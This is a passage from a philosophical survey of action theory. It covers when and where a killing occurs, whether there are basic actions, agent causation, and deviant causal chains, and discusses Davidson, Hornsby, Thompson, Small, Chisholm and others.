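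One way to avoid concluding that dead agents act is to let a killing outlast the agent's action. Pietroski's proposal allows this, since on his view Booth's only action ended long before Lincoln died, but the larger event we call a killing did not. *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* reaches a similar position by treating killings as processes, which can change over time and may never be completed. If a man mixes a cake and puts it in the oven for forty minutes, the baking of the cake goes on after he has stopped doing anything. Similarly, the killing of the king starts as something the queen is doing and continues in his body after she has finished. We can say that she *was killing* the king before he died without saying that she *had killed* him, just as someone can be building a house that never gets built.

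This view keeps what is most plausible in both of the others, since the queen stops acting when she has poured the poison and the killing ends when the king dies. But it too has an odd result, since on the second day of the king's illness a killing is going on although nobody is killing anyone. If the queen's action is only the first stage of the killing, this view matches Davidson's on how long she acted and differs only on whether "the killing" refers to her action or to the longer process.

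### Killing someone who is still alive

In 1969 Davidson accepted that the poisoner had killed the traveller long before the traveller died, and thought we only needed to understand why this sounds false.

Part of Davidson's explanation was that in April someone might know that the man had poured poison into the tank without knowing that this was a killing. To call the pouring a killing is to say that it caused a death, and we are not inclined to say this until the death occurs. As the death becomes more certain, it sounds less strange to tell the man, "You have killed him." Davidson also thought that a long delay makes the description less apt, because more can go wrong in the meantime, and we then have less reason to treat the action alone as the cause.

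Davidson also suspected a confusion between two ways of describing events. The rolling of a stone to the bottom of a hill isn't over until the stone gets there, because the description mentions the state in which the event ends. By contrast, Jones has invited Smith to a party only if the invitation arrives, but he has finished inviting him when he drops the card in the mail. Davidson took killing to be like inviting, while on the component view it is like the rolling of the stone. The comparison with inviting helps make his view less strange, but it can't settle the matter, since a component theorist may say that the inviting isn't over until the card arrives.

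Pfeifer gives an example in which people seem to talk as Davidson would like. A Mafia boss turned informer is guarded at all times except during a thirty-second elevator ride to his penthouse, which he takes alone because he is claustrophobic. A former underling opens the elevator's ceiling and shoots him. The boss falls out at the top, mumbles for a while and dies. The district attorney demands to know when they killed him. The police lieutenant says it was during the elevator ride, and adds that his men had tried to get the killer's name before the boss died.

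The lieutenant's answer sounds literal and true, although the boss was still alive when the ride ended. Thomson had dismissed talk of killing people who are still alive as "the 'Hollywood' use of language". That label fits a line like "You've killed me!" but not the lieutenant's dry report. Pfeifer adds that the recoil might have thrown the gunman down the elevator shaft, killing him first. It would then be absurd to say that he was still killing the boss after his own death. But the boss lived for only a few minutes. If he had lived for three months in a hospital in another city, "They killed him in the elevator" would sound much less natural. The example shows that the date of a killing needn't always include the death, but it doesn't make the poisoner's case sound any better.

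Davidson went further in a footnote about Hamlet. At the end of the play, Hamlet has been wounded with a sword poisoned as part of the king's plot, and he kills the king before dying himself. Davidson wrote that Hamlet thereby avenges his own murder, which he could not do unless he had already been murdered. Thomson was reluctant to accept that Hamlet fights on after his own murder, and so were some philosophers who agreed with Davidson that there was only one action.

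### Descriptions that become true later

In *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, Bennett (1973) defends the view that the shooting and the killing are one action, without saying that the victim was killed before he died. In his example, A shoots B in a duel at dawn, and B dies at dusk. A performs only one action on B, and if B's bullet kills A immediately, we can't say that A did anything to B later that day. Bennett proposes that the action was a shooting at dawn and *became* a killing at dusk.

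An action can acquire new characteristics after it is over. Bennett points out that a man can become notorious after his death, because notoriety depends on what other people think of him. Similarly, an insult can become famous long after someone utters it. In 1813, somebody gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal*, but the birth didn't fit this description until about 1880, when Wagner composed the opera. A shooting becomes fatal when it leads to a death, and Bennett thinks that it becomes a killing in the same way.

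Davidson made the same point in "Adverbs of Action" (1985) with the example of a grandfather. A man isn't anybody's grandfather until his first grandchild is born, and by then he may be dead. The birth lets us describe him in a new way without changing who he was. If this is right, the killing could be the same event as the pouring, even though nobody could call the pouring a killing in April.

The law seems to work this way. If A shoots B and B survives for a time, the police may charge A with assault and then change the charge to homicide when B dies. On Bennett's account, they can do this because what A did has become a homicide. Similarly, Bennett holds that when Hamlet stabbed the king, the king had already made an attempt on Hamlet's life that would become a murder when Hamlet died. So Hamlet had something to avenge, although nobody had yet murdered him.

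A critic may reply that this only postpones the problem. Once B has died, we can truly say that the shooting was the killing. The shooting took place at dawn, so it seems that A killed B at dawn, hours before B died. Bennett has to say that at noon the event we now call the killing had occurred, but A had not yet killed B. He admits that this sounds "most peculiar" without an explanation. But the two claims are consistent, just as in 1820 the birth of the composer of *Parsifal* had already taken place, although nobody had yet composed *Parsifal*.

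Bennett's treatment of the present tense is less convincing. He holds that "A is killing B" would have been false if said at dawn, because B took hours to die. Pfeifer imagines a child who tells two police officers that her father is killing her mother. They find him choking the mother and pull him away in time to save her. What the child said seems to have been true, although her mother didn't die. Pfeifer compares killing with cleaning, since you can be cleaning something even if you are interrupted and it never gets clean. So "A is killing B" can be true even if B doesn't die, although "A killed B" still requires B's death.

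### Two events, two dates

In "Adverbs of Action", Davidson abandoned his solution of 1969 but kept the claim that there is only one action. His new example was Arthur, who puts a time bomb in a suitcase and puts the suitcase on an aeroplane. The bomb later destroys the plane. There are three descriptions to consider:

- Arthur's placing the bomb
- the destruction of the aeroplane
- Arthur's destroying the aeroplane

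The placing caused the destruction, so these are two events. Davidson held that Arthur's destroying the plane was his placing the bomb, since he did nothing else. But he now thought that "How many actions did Arthur perform?" and "When did Arthur destroy the aeroplane?" are questions of different kinds. The second asks about the sentence "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane", which doesn't name any event. Davidson analysed it in the same way as "I alerted the burglar":

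∃e ∃f [Agent(Arthur, e) & Destruction(f, the aeroplane) & Caused(e, f)]

The sentence concerns two events, something Arthur did and the destruction it caused. These may have happened at quite different times, so a full answer to "When?" gives both when Arthur acted and when the plane was destroyed.

The mistake in the argument about the poisoner is therefore the step from "the killing was over in March" to "by April the man had killed the traveller". The first statement concerns the action, which was over. On the new analysis, the second requires both that the man had acted and that the traveller had died. In April the man had acted but the traveller was still alive, so the second statement was false.

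The action itself still has one date, because "Arthur's destroying the aeroplane" means the action of Arthur's that caused a destruction of the aeroplane. Davidson thought that this also lets us prove the identity:

1. Arthur's destroying the aeroplane was the one action of his that caused its destruction.
2. His placing the bomb was an action of his that caused its destruction.
3. Only one action of his caused its destruction.
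4. Therefore, his destroying the aeroplane was his placing the bomb.

The proof is valid, but a component theorist, who thinks Arthur's destroying the plane included its destruction, will deny the first premise. The third premise is also a large assumption, which Davidson grants himself "in the framework of the story". In real life Arthur would also have bought explosives and set a timer, and these actions would have helped to cause the destruction too, so no single action of his would be *the* one that caused it. Davidson would need a way to distinguish destroying the plane from preparing to destroy it. In "Agency" he separated loading a gun from firing it by relying on what we would ordinarily say, but a bomb plot may have no obvious last step.

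Even so, the analysis removes the component theorist's best argument. Under Thomson's rule about dates, any true answer about when a killing happened must include both the act and the death. Davidson can accept this as a rule about sentences such as "The man killed the traveller between March and October", which concern both events, without concluding that the two events are parts of one long action. The same analysis applies when nobody acts. As Davidson observed, "The sun melted the snow" also involves two events in different places and perhaps at different times, so we can't expect a single answer to where and when the sun melted the snow.

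### A death at sea

The place of an action raises the same difficulty, and Davidson found a court case that depended on it. Robert Thomas and a man named Humphries were crossing from Liverpool to Dublin on an Irish ship. Both had been drinking. Around midnight, about fifteen miles from the coast of Wales, they fought, and Humphries went overboard and was lost. An Irish court convicted Thomas of manslaughter. He appealed, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction because the death hadn't occurred on the ship.

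Thomas's lawyer argued that the court could try only offences that were committed and completed on board. He described manslaughter as a "complex crime" with two ingredients, an unlawful act that causes the death and the death itself. If Humphries died in the sea, the crime was completed off the ship. This argument is very close to the component view.

The appeal failed. Davidson agreed with the result but thought the court deserved "only a pass" for its reasoning. He thought it should have held that Thomas both committed and completed the crime on board. The unlawful act doesn't include the death, even though the definition of manslaughter mentions one. He accused the lawyer of confusing an ingredient of the concept with an ingredient of the crime. Davidson would say that "it" is ambiguous in the question "Where did it happen?", since Thomas acted on the ship and Humphries died in the sea.

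The court could have reached the same result without accepting Davidson's view. It might have held that an Irish court has jurisdiction if any essential part of a crime takes place on an Irish ship, and on the component view an essential part of this one did. A legislature that accepted Davidson's view could still decide that manslaughter cases belong to the courts of the place where the victim dies. So an account of how long an action lasts doesn't determine which court should try Thomas.

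The table applies the identity, fine-grained and component views to the poisoning of the space traveller. For the fine-grained view, it follows Goldman in taking an act and any act it generates to be done at the same time.

| | Identity view | Fine-grained view | Component view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many actions? | One, which was both a pouring and a killing | Two, of which the pouring generated the killing | Two, of which the pouring is part of the killing |
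| When did the killing take place? | In March | In March | From March to October |
| Where did it take place? | On Earth | On Earth | It began on Earth and ended on Mars |
| What must the view explain away? | It sounds false that the killing took place months before the death | The killing still comes before the death, and the man did nothing beyond pouring the poison | The action continues after the man has finished, and even if he has died |

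## What the basic action is, and whether there is one

Davidson and Goldman disagree about how many actions the man who alerts the prowler performs, but both start with his moving his finger. Component theorists also hold that a killing begins with something the killer does directly. It can seem obvious that some actions must be basic, since if I could do each thing only by first doing another, I could never start.

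Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, puts this argument in terms of know-how. A Gibson is a Martini with a cocktail onion. I may know that one makes a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding the onion, but I can't use this knowledge unless I also know how to mix a Martini. If I know only that one mixes a Martini by doing something else, I need to know how to do that other thing too. Even an infinite supply of such knowledge wouldn't help, because I couldn't use any piece of it without already being able to use another. So there must be some things I know how to do directly.

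We learn little from the argument about what basic actions are. Danto remarked that they are "specified by logical erasure", since we define them only by what they lack. The same kind of act can be basic on one occasion and not on another. Raising my right arm is basic if I simply raise it, but not if I lift it with my left. Davidson and Danto held that basic actions are always bodily movements. Other philosophers also count practised skills, such as tying a shoelace or playing a scale. A few have concluded that no action is basic in the usual sense.

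### Muscles, brains and shoelaces

Davidson's broad idea of bodily movement has to cover standing fast, deciding and computing.

Standing fast is the easiest of these to include. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, imagines someone so tempted by a box of chocolates that she has to tense her muscles to hold herself back. Her tensing is an event, and it might be her refraining. But if someone else decides not to take a chocolate and doesn't reach for one, no event in her body seems to be her refraining. We explain such cases in the same way as ordinary actions. A performer who wants revenge on a producer may spoil the show by drugging the star's drink or by failing to turn up, and "she wanted revenge" explains either equally well. Davidson could say that only drugging the drink is an action, but his account would then leave out some of what people intentionally do.

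Deciding and computing are harder to describe as movements. Someone who works out 17 × 6 in her head may do it by working out 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 and adding the results. Eventually she comes to a step she doesn't do by doing anything else, such as recalling that 7 × 6 is 42. So mental arithmetic seems to include basic actions, none of which requires her to move a part of her body. Something happens in her brain, but counting that as a bodily movement would mean counting digestion as one too. Davidson put these cases aside because his argument about the queen doesn't depend on them, but they count against his remark that we never do more than move our bodies.

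Even for ordinary physical actions, Davidson had two objections to answer. One is that when I point my finger, I make it move by contracting certain muscles, and perhaps I make them contract by causing an event in my brain, so pointing my finger is not basic. Davidson granted that I may do all this, but he held that doing something that causes my finger to move is the same action as moving my finger, not a cause of it. We are describing one action by an earlier and a later event in the same causal chain, as when we say that the queen moved her hand and that she killed the king.

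This shows that there needn't be a second action, but not which description is basic. If the basic description is the one that comes earliest in the chain of causes, it should mention my brain. If it is the one that describes something I don't do by doing something else, it should mention my finger. Small calls actions that are basic in the second sense "teleologically" basic. The order of causes and the order of means can run in opposite directions. If a physiotherapist asks me to contract my biceps, I do so by bending my arm, although the contraction makes the arm bend. Davidson defined primitive actions by their causal relations to the agent's other acts, but his choice of finger movements as examples makes better sense if he had the order of means in mind.

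The other objection is that some basic actions seem to include more than a bodily movement. I can't describe how my fingers move when I tie my shoelaces without mentioning the laces, and I can't make the same movements without them (though I might learn to, as a trick). Speaking is similar, since most people don't know what their tongues do when they say a word. So perhaps the basic action includes the motion of the laces, or of the air. Davidson replied that I know my finger movements as the ones that tying my laces requires. That description mentions an effect of the movements, but he held that it only has to be true of the movements themselves.

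Davidson is right that we can pick out a cause by its effect. But my knowledge of the finger movements I make when tying my shoelaces seems to depend entirely on my knowing how to tie them. If basic actions are those we know how to do directly, this is a reason to count tying my shoelaces as basic, as Setiya and others do.

In *The Province of Human Agency* (2018), Anton Ford argues that when someone peels an apple, her power to act extends beyond her hands to the apple itself. He calls this view materialism, and calls Davidson's corporealism. Tschögl explains in *Three Fronts of Intentional Action* (2024) that philosophers like Davidson accuse an older tradition of dualism because it confined agency to acts of will and excluded bodily movements. Ford makes the same charge against them because they separate our bodily movements just as sharply from the things those movements change. He concludes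 that Davidson's position has the weaknesses of both its rivals and the strengths of neither, so we must either confine agency to the will or extend it to the things we act on.

The comparison does give Davidson reason to explain why the skin is such an important boundary. He can't just point out that I need an apple to peel one, because I also need working nerves to move my hand. But Ford's view has trouble with mental arithmetic too, since someone doing a sum in her head isn't working on any material, unless numbers count as one.

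### Trying and moving

"Move" is an ambiguous verb. In "I moved my arm" it is transitive and takes an object, while in "my arm moved" it is intransitive. "The movement of my arm" can therefore refer either to my moving my arm or to the arm's motion, which could also occur if the wind blew it. In *Actions* (1980), Hornsby argued that these are two events and that the action is the earlier one. We can set out the reasoning as follows:

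1. My moving my arm causes my arm's motion.
2. Nothing causes itself.
3. So my moving my arm is not my arm's motion.
4. A cause of this kind comes before its effect, and what comes before the motion and produces it happens inside my body.
5. So my moving my arm happens inside my body.

Hornsby identified this inner event with my *trying* to move my arm. O'Shaughnessy also identified bodily actions with tryings, though he allowed a successful trying to include the limb's motion. Both thought that we try to do whatever we intentionally do, even when it would be odd to say so. Suppose I flip a switch easily while an onlooker wrongly suspects that it is jammed. She can truly say that I am trying to flip it. Her suspicion doesn't make me try, so I would have been trying even if she hadn't been there. This conclusion contradicts Davidson's claim that we normally do such things without trying.

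Davidson has reason to accept the first premise. He distinguished the queen's killing the king from the death it caused, and tripping oneself from the tripping that results. James Montmarquet used this against him, arguing that if raising my arm causes my arm to go up, the raising must be something internal, and so no action is a bodily movement.

Fink replies that Montmarquet has confused the two senses of "movement". When Davidson says that all actions are bodily movements, he means that every action is an agent's *moving* his or her body. Davidson had already criticized Melden in 1963 for identifying someone's raising an arm with the arm's going up. Fink's reply removes the contradiction, but he concedes a lot. He describes my moving my finger as bringing about internal events that cause the finger to move, which is very close to the view that actions happen inside the body.

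Fink's definition of "primitive" is also a problem. He calls a description of an action primitive if it mentions none of the action's effects. But "I moved my finger", read transitively, mentions the finger's motion, which he counts as an effect. So the description isn't primitive by his definition, and it is hard to think of an everyday description of a physical action that would be. Davidson required only that the description fit the cause, which is better.

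Treating actions as tryings has a clear advantage when a man tries to move a paralyzed finger and fails. Davidson has no bodily movement to identify with the trying in this case. On Hornsby's early view, the trying is the same sort of event that occurs when a person does move a finger, but here it doesn't make the finger move. If the finger had moved, that event would have been his moving it.

The main problem is that actions become invisible. If your raising your arm happens inside you and your arm's going up is only its effect, then nobody ever sees you raise your arm. Seeing the action by seeing its effect sounds more like inferring a fire from smoke than seeing the fire.

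Another worry is that if our basic actions occur further inside the body than the limb, we may have no power to move our limbs at all. Hornsby finds this conclusion in David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that anatomy shows our power acts directly only on muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", and concluded that we have no power to move our limbs. She objects that we plainly do produce effects we intend, including movements of our limbs. Her early view doesn't lead to Hume's conclusion, since my trying to move my arm can be my moving it because the trying makes the arm move, much as the queen's hand movement can be a killing. But her early view does place everything we do at some distance from what we take ourselves to be doing.

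In 2004 Hornsby still refused to identify someone's moving her leg with the leg's motion, but she later changed her mind. In *Actions and Activity* (2012), she treats raising an arm as an activity in which a person causes her arm to go up for as long as she is raising it. There is one event, which we can see happen and can describe either as her raising her arm or as her arm's going up. The raising doesn't come first and then produce the rising. If a gust of wind had lifted the arm, the event would have been her arm's going up but not her raising it.

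She avoids the argument above by rejecting its first premise. On her new view, "raise" describes an agent causing something in the course of an activity, not one event causing another. This is a more natural account of what we see when somebody waves, but it explains the case of the paralyzed man less neatly. He isn't raising or moving anything, so we need a separate account of what he did when he tried. Davidson would also ask what it means for an agent to cause something if it doesn't mean that one event causes another.

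### Pushing a stone halfway

In *Life and Action* (2008), the American philosopher Michael Thompson argued that there is no smallest thing we do intentionally. He began with cases where we explain one action by another, such as "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette". *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks 2009) contrasts these "naive" explanations with "sophisticated" ones, like Davidson's, that cite desires and beliefs. Breaking the eggs is a part of making the omelette, whereas flipping a switch may be the same action as turning on a light.

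It seems that this division into parts must come to an end. Writing the word "action" has writing the letter "a" as a part, but writing the letter doesn't seem to have further intentional actions as parts. Thompson's argument that it must have them concerns someone who intentionally pushes a stone along a path from a point α to a point ω:

1. To push the stone from α to ω, I have to push it to β, which is about halfway.
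2. When I set off, it is as true that I am pushing it to β as that I am pushing it to ω.
3. Suppose a curtain hides the second half of the path. If you ask why I am pushing the stone to β, I can answer, "Because I'm pushing it to ω."
4. So I push the stone to β intentionally, as part of pushing it to ω.
5. The same reasoning applies to the point halfway between α and β, and so on.

If I intentionally push a stone along a path *L* meters long, I also intentionally push it *L*/2 meters, *L*/4 meters and, for every whole number *n*, *L*/2ⁿ meters. None of these pushes is the shortest, so none is a basic action from which the others start. Thompson thought the same was true of raising an arm, because the arm has to travel from one position to another.

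Small points out that the argument works even when nothing moves. If I wait for a bus from noon until 12:07, I also wait until 12:02, and I do so because I am waiting for the bus. The argument seems to apply to anything that takes time, although Setiya had claimed that it wouldn't apply to staying still or to most mental actions.

Setiya's main objection is that I don't care whether the stone passes through β. That is a consequence I could foresee, like the noise of a gun, and not a means I choose. Small finds this comparison strange, because a silencer lets someone fire a gun quietly, but nothing could let me wait until 12:07 without waiting until 12:02. Small's point about the comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to step 4, because a consequence doesn't become one of my means just because I can't avoid it.

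Small has a better objection of his own. If someone doesn't know how to make an omelette, you teach her something useful by telling her to start by breaking an egg, but nothing by telling her to do some of the omelette-making and then the rest. "Push it halfway, then push it the rest of the way" also divides up the action without explaining how to do it, so it is hard to see how pushing it halfway could be a means I use to push it all the way.

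In *Basic Activity*, Hornsby rejects the argument for a different reason. We can divide a film of a man buttering toast into as many stretches as we like, but it doesn't follow that he did something different in each one. Similarly, if we choose a random point δ on the stone's path, the person pushing needn't know where δ is. He would have had to find out if you had told him to push the stone to δ. He didn't need to know this to push the stone past δ, so he didn't intentionally push it to δ.

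Hornsby also questions Thompson's assumption that an intentional action always begins with a smaller one done for its sake. In her example, Clare goes for a run with no distance in mind, notices after a quarter of a mile that the track has distance markings, and decides to run a mile. Hornsby thinks Clare then runs a mile intentionally, although she didn't run the first quarter because she was running a mile. Thompson could answer that Clare only *finished* a mile intentionally, and we can divide what she did after her decision in the usual way. Clare's run is therefore less of a problem for him than the example of the randomly chosen point, which shows that being able to divide an action in time or space isn't the same as being able to divide what the agent intends.

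Even if Thompson's argument succeeded, it wouldn't affect Davidson's claim that the queen performed only one action. Davidson called an action primitive if we can't analyze it in terms of its causal relations to the agent's other acts, and pushing a stone halfway is part of pushing it all the way, not a cause of it. The queen's hand also passed through a halfway point, but it doesn't follow that her killing the king was a separate action from her moving her hand.

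### Actions the agent only starts

In "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013), the philosopher Douglas Lavin used a version of Thompson's argument and added another objection. Suppose tying my shoelaces is basic, so that I don't do it by intentionally doing anything else. My intention then starts the process, and my fingers carry it out. Lavin thought that I would be delegating the task to another power and could at best watch it get done. He compared such an agent to the person in Marx who has the ideas while others do the work on the factory floor. He argued that a basic action, understood this way, isn't an action.

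Small develops the complaint by asking what makes it true that I am tying my shoes when I have made one loop in a lace. When I am making a sandwich, my plan makes it true that I am making one. I have buttered the bread and am cutting cheese because these are steps in making the sandwich, and I know this without watching myself. But many philosophers describe basic actions as having no steps that the agent thinks about or controls. Steward, for instance, says that when she types, her fingers "just get on with the job by themselves". On that description, a routine in my fingers makes it true that I am tying my shoes, and I can learn about that routine only by looking.

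Small gives an example of being only an observer of something one has done. You slam your hand on a table and knock over the first of a long row of dominoes. You and the friend who spent the morning setting them up watch in horror as the rest fall. You knocked them all down, but once the first has fallen, you are as much a spectator as your friend. Small worries that if your intention to tie your shoelaces only starts the process, you are likewise only a spectator of your own fingers.

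Fingers differ from dominoes, however, because a typist can stop, slow down or change a word halfway through, although she has no idea which finger comes next. Her intention therefore does more than start the movement, even if it contains no instructions for each finger. Hornsby makes a similar point about Jones. Someone studying how to butter toast may divide what he does into strokes along the bread and trips to the butter, but Jones, who has the skill, just butters the toast. He can do it thoughtfully without thinking of each stroke as a means to the next.

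Small isn't satisfied by this, because "thoughtfully" may only name what we need to explain. He argues that an intention with no steps in it carries no information to guide the movements, and that people must normally know which basic actions they are performing without observing them. Setiya challenges the second claim with the example of a man whose hand was recently paralyzed, who tries to clench his fist and succeeds although he had no confidence that he would. Small replies that this exception no more refutes a claim about the normal case than albino ravens refute the claim that ravens are black. He also says that he is asking defenders of the common view for an explanation, not proving that they can't give one. This is the right way to take the complaint. It shows that calling something a skill doesn't explain why exercising it is something I do, but it doesn't show that my intention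 has to include every movement of my fingers.

### Movement plus something else

Lavin thought that causal theorists need basic actions. They explain an action as an event, such as an arm's going up, together with a mental cause. They assume that the event could have happened without the agent having anything in mind. If an agent's reasoning about means and ends shaped every part of her movement, there would be no such event for the theory to start from.

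Ford had raised a more general objection to theories of this kind. They are meant to answer Wittgenstein's question about what is left when we subtract the arm's going up from someone's raising it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics call them "additive". We can define a bachelor as a man who is unmarried because we can explain "unmarried" without mentioning bachelors, but we can't define red as a color with some further feature, since the only feature that would do is being red. Ford (2008), in *Action and Generality*, argues that actions aren't related to events as bachelors are to men. He holds that people who act must think of what they are doing as an action. Whatever we add to "event" to define action must therefore mention the agent's thought, and because that thought is about action, the definition would be circular.

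Defining an action by its causes can be circular. If we say that an arm's going up is a case of signalling when an intention to signal causes it, we explain an action by a thought about an action, because an intention to signal is an intention to *do* something. A causal theorist could instead describe what the agent has in mind as a result, such as the arm's being up. This would make the definition less circular but also less accurate, because someone who wants her arm to be up may be hoping that a nurse will lift it.

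This objection applies less to Davidson than to some of his followers, because he didn't claim to have reduced action to anything simpler. Ford's premise is also doubtful. A toddler who throws a spoon on the floor is surely acting, but she may not yet think of anything as an action. Ford's alternative, that an action is a system of means and ends which the agent thinks of as such a system, requires even more of her.

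Additive accounts still have defenders. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls, which is how a wink differs from a twitch of the eye. Like Davidson, she uses "movement" broadly. Her three conditions for control concern the mover's aim, what would happen in other possible circumstances, and what explains the movement. Whether Ford's objection applies depends on the aim. If the mover must aim to act, the account is circular. The account avoids the objection if the mover need only aim at some result, such as a closed eye, and the other two conditions can rule out cases like the nurse.

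### Skills with parts

Lavin argues that even when an agent does something she knows how to do directly, her action has parts for her. Someone may know no general procedure for turning left on skis, but each time she turns, she has to do it in a particular place, past this patch of ice and down that slope, and she chooses her path accordingly. Small agrees that circumstances matter in this way but doubts that they can provide all of an action's structure. If walking and running had no parts for the person who knows how to do them, walking from here to that tree and running from here to that tree would be the same to her, because the places are the same.

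Small therefore proposes that skills have parts of a special kind. The steps in making a cheese and pickle sandwich are independent of the sandwich, since you can butter bread or cut cheese without ever having heard of one. But the parts of a short parallel turn on skis depend on the turn. The instructions in a German skiing manual include extending your legs explosively, supporting yourself on the downhill pole, and swinging your legs but not your hips. Nobody really grasps these instructions without learning to make the turn. A beginner follows them one by one, and his turns are stiff. An expert just turns, but the parts are still in what she knows. She can exaggerate the swing of her legs to show a friend what to do, spend an hour practising the extension, or deliberately press on the wrong ski so that she falls and her friend wins the race.

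On this view, the expert's turn is basic in the sense the argument about the Gibson requires, since she doesn't need to work out how to do it from other things she knows how to do. But her legs don't simply take over from her. This is a good description of skills that people learn and teach. Someone might object that the expert thinks about the parts only when she has a special purpose, such as teaching or losing, and not on an ordinary run. Small can reply that she could hardly use the parts when she wanted to if they weren't already part of her skill. That shows she knows the parts, but not that she intends each of them every time she turns.

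The proposal fits simple bodily movements less well. There is no practice of raising one's arm, as there is of skiing, and no manual divides it into steps. Small answers that we learn to control our bodies by learning to reach, grasp and wave, and that raising an arm for its own sake is an abstraction from these actions. This may be true of arms, but it is less plausible for someone who discovers that she can wiggle her ears. She has no further purpose in doing it, and she can't tell anyone how she does it. Davidson's idea of a basic action still seems right for a movement like that.

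## What ties an agent to a basic action

If a woman wiggles her ears, her ears move because she moves them. If a doctor made them move in the same way with an electric current, she would have done nothing. Davidson's account of effects doesn't explain this difference, because it assumes that the wiggling was her action. At the end of "Agency" he could not explain the difference without mentioning intention, and he left open whether anything simpler could explain intention itself.

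Some philosophers think that an agent herself causes her basic actions, in a way that doesn't reduce to one event causing another. Davidson thought that her desires and beliefs cause them, though he came to doubt that anyone could say exactly how.

### Agents as causes

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, arrived at agent causation through a puzzle about responsibility. Suppose one man shoots another. If earlier events caused the shot, including his coming to want the victim dead, Chisholm thought the man could not have done otherwise and wasn't responsible. If nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it either. Chisholm concluded that the man himself, and not another event, caused at least one event in the shooting.

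He illustrated this with Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. The hand's motion causes the staff's motion, muscles cause the hand to move, and something in the brain causes the muscles to contract. But the man himself, rather than any earlier event, causes something in his brain. On this view, each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". Richard Taylor, another American defender of agent causation, held more simply that nothing counts as an act unless an agent causes it.

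Davidson answered with a dilemma. If I cause a basic action, such as moving my finger, then my causing it either is or is not a further event.

- If it is, it presumably comes before the action. If it is also something I do, then I moved my finger by doing something else, and moving my finger wasn't basic after all. If it isn't something I do, we have explained an action by a causing that is not a doing, which is more obscure than what we wanted to explain.
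- If it isn't a further event, then "I caused my action" tells us only that I was its agent. The word "caused" adds nothing.

Davidson contrasted agent causation with a brick breaking a window. In the brick's case, we can look for a law that connects events like the brick's motion with events like the breakage. Agent causation involves only one event and no law, so he thought it explained nothing.

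Chisholm had already considered the second half of the dilemma. If nothing else happens in the man when he causes an event in his brain, how does his causing it differ from its just happening? Chisholm's only answer was that in one case the man caused it. But he thought everyone who believes in causes has the same difficulty. If someone asks how causing an event differs from merely coming before it, we can only answer that the first event caused the second. Following the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, Chisholm suggested that we get our idea of a cause from our own power to make things happen.

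This is a fair reply to the charge that agent causation is uniquely mysterious, but it does little to show that agent causation explains anything. If I say that the brick's motion broke the window, you can ask how fast the brick was going and what happens when bricks hit other windows. Chisholm's claim about the man and his brain gives us nothing similar to investigate. He accepted that there can be no strict science of human action, but that doesn't tell us what being the agent consists in.

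Alvarez and Hyman set out a further problem with Taylor's version in *Agents and their actions*. If every action is an event that its agent causes, and causing it is also an action, then the agent must cause that causing too, and so on without end. Taylor could say that some causings aren't actions, but he would then need a way to tell which ones are. It wouldn't help to say that only the intentional ones are, since on his view an intentional action would presumably be one that the agent intentionally caused.

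### The climber and the wild pigs

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson asked whether one could define intentional action by its mental causes. Desires and beliefs seem to be suitable causes. Coming to have a desire is not normally something a person does, so a desire can cause a basic action without being an earlier action. A desire is also much more familiar than a causing that isn't a doing. But desires and beliefs can cause just what they favor without producing an intentional action.

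Davidson takes one of his examples from the philosopher Daniel Bennett. A man tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead, believed that shooting would kill him, and did cause his death by shooting, yet it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally.

Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to rid himself of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally.

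Both are cases of causal deviance, but the deviance occurs at different points. The man with the gun performed a basic action, since he pulled the trigger intentionally. The deviance came only afterwards, which philosophers call consequential deviance. In the climber's case the deviance is basic, because it comes between his mental states and the movement of his hand. He performed no action in losing his grip, so his case is the one that matters for the tie between agents and basic actions.

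The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed handling cases like the one with the pigs by requiring the chain of causes to roughly match the agent's reasoning. The gunman expected the bullet to kill his victim, and his plan didn't include the pigs. It's unclear how rough the match may be, for example whether the bullet could have bounced off a rock, but the proposal correctly identifies the problem as a mismatch between the plan and what happened. It doesn't help with the climber, because his reasoning had only one step, from loosening his hold to being rid of the weight, and events followed that step exactly.

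Davidson considered requiring the climber's want and belief to cause a further want to loosen his hold. But the original want and belief might cause this new want in an odd way too, and the new want might itself unnerve him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

Davidson also had a general reason to despair of defining "the right way" for attitudes to cause an action. A complete definition would list conditions under which a person always acts intentionally, so it would also give us a law for predicting behavior. Proposed laws of this kind rely on phrases such as "no overriding want", and usually the only evidence that a want was overriding is that the person acted on it. Davidson thought that to make such a law precise, we would have to talk about physical states instead of wants. He argued elsewhere that no strict laws connect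 the two. We keep the phrase "in the right way" because we have no exact law to replace it.

In "Intending" (1978), Davidson admitted that in 1963 he had expected to describe, without circularity, the right way for a desire and belief to cause an action. He still thought the causal theory was an achievement because it explains acting with an intention using only desires, beliefs, actions and ordinary causation, without mysterious acts of will. He called this a reduction in what we have to believe exists, rather than a definition. Similarly, one can hold that every chair consists entirely of atoms without being able to define "chair" in terms of atoms. The position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the loosening of the climber's hand is not his action, when the same movement, caused by the same want and belief, could have been.

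### Proximate causes and sensitivity

Other causal theorists have kept working on the problem. The American philosopher Alfred Mele proposed that an intention to do something now must be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing in between. This excludes the climber's case, because he formed no intention to let go. Even if he had, and the intention had frightened him, his nervousness would have come between the intention and the loosening of his grip.

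However, something always comes between an intention and a hand's movement, since signals have to travel down the arm and muscles have to contract. Mele replies that the action has already begun when the first signals leave the brain. This puts the start of every action inside the body, which Davidson would need to be persuaded to accept. It also links the intention only to the start of the action. A climber might begin to open his hand deliberately, panic at the first slip of the rope, and lose control of his fingers. The proposal therefore needs a condition on how the movement continues.

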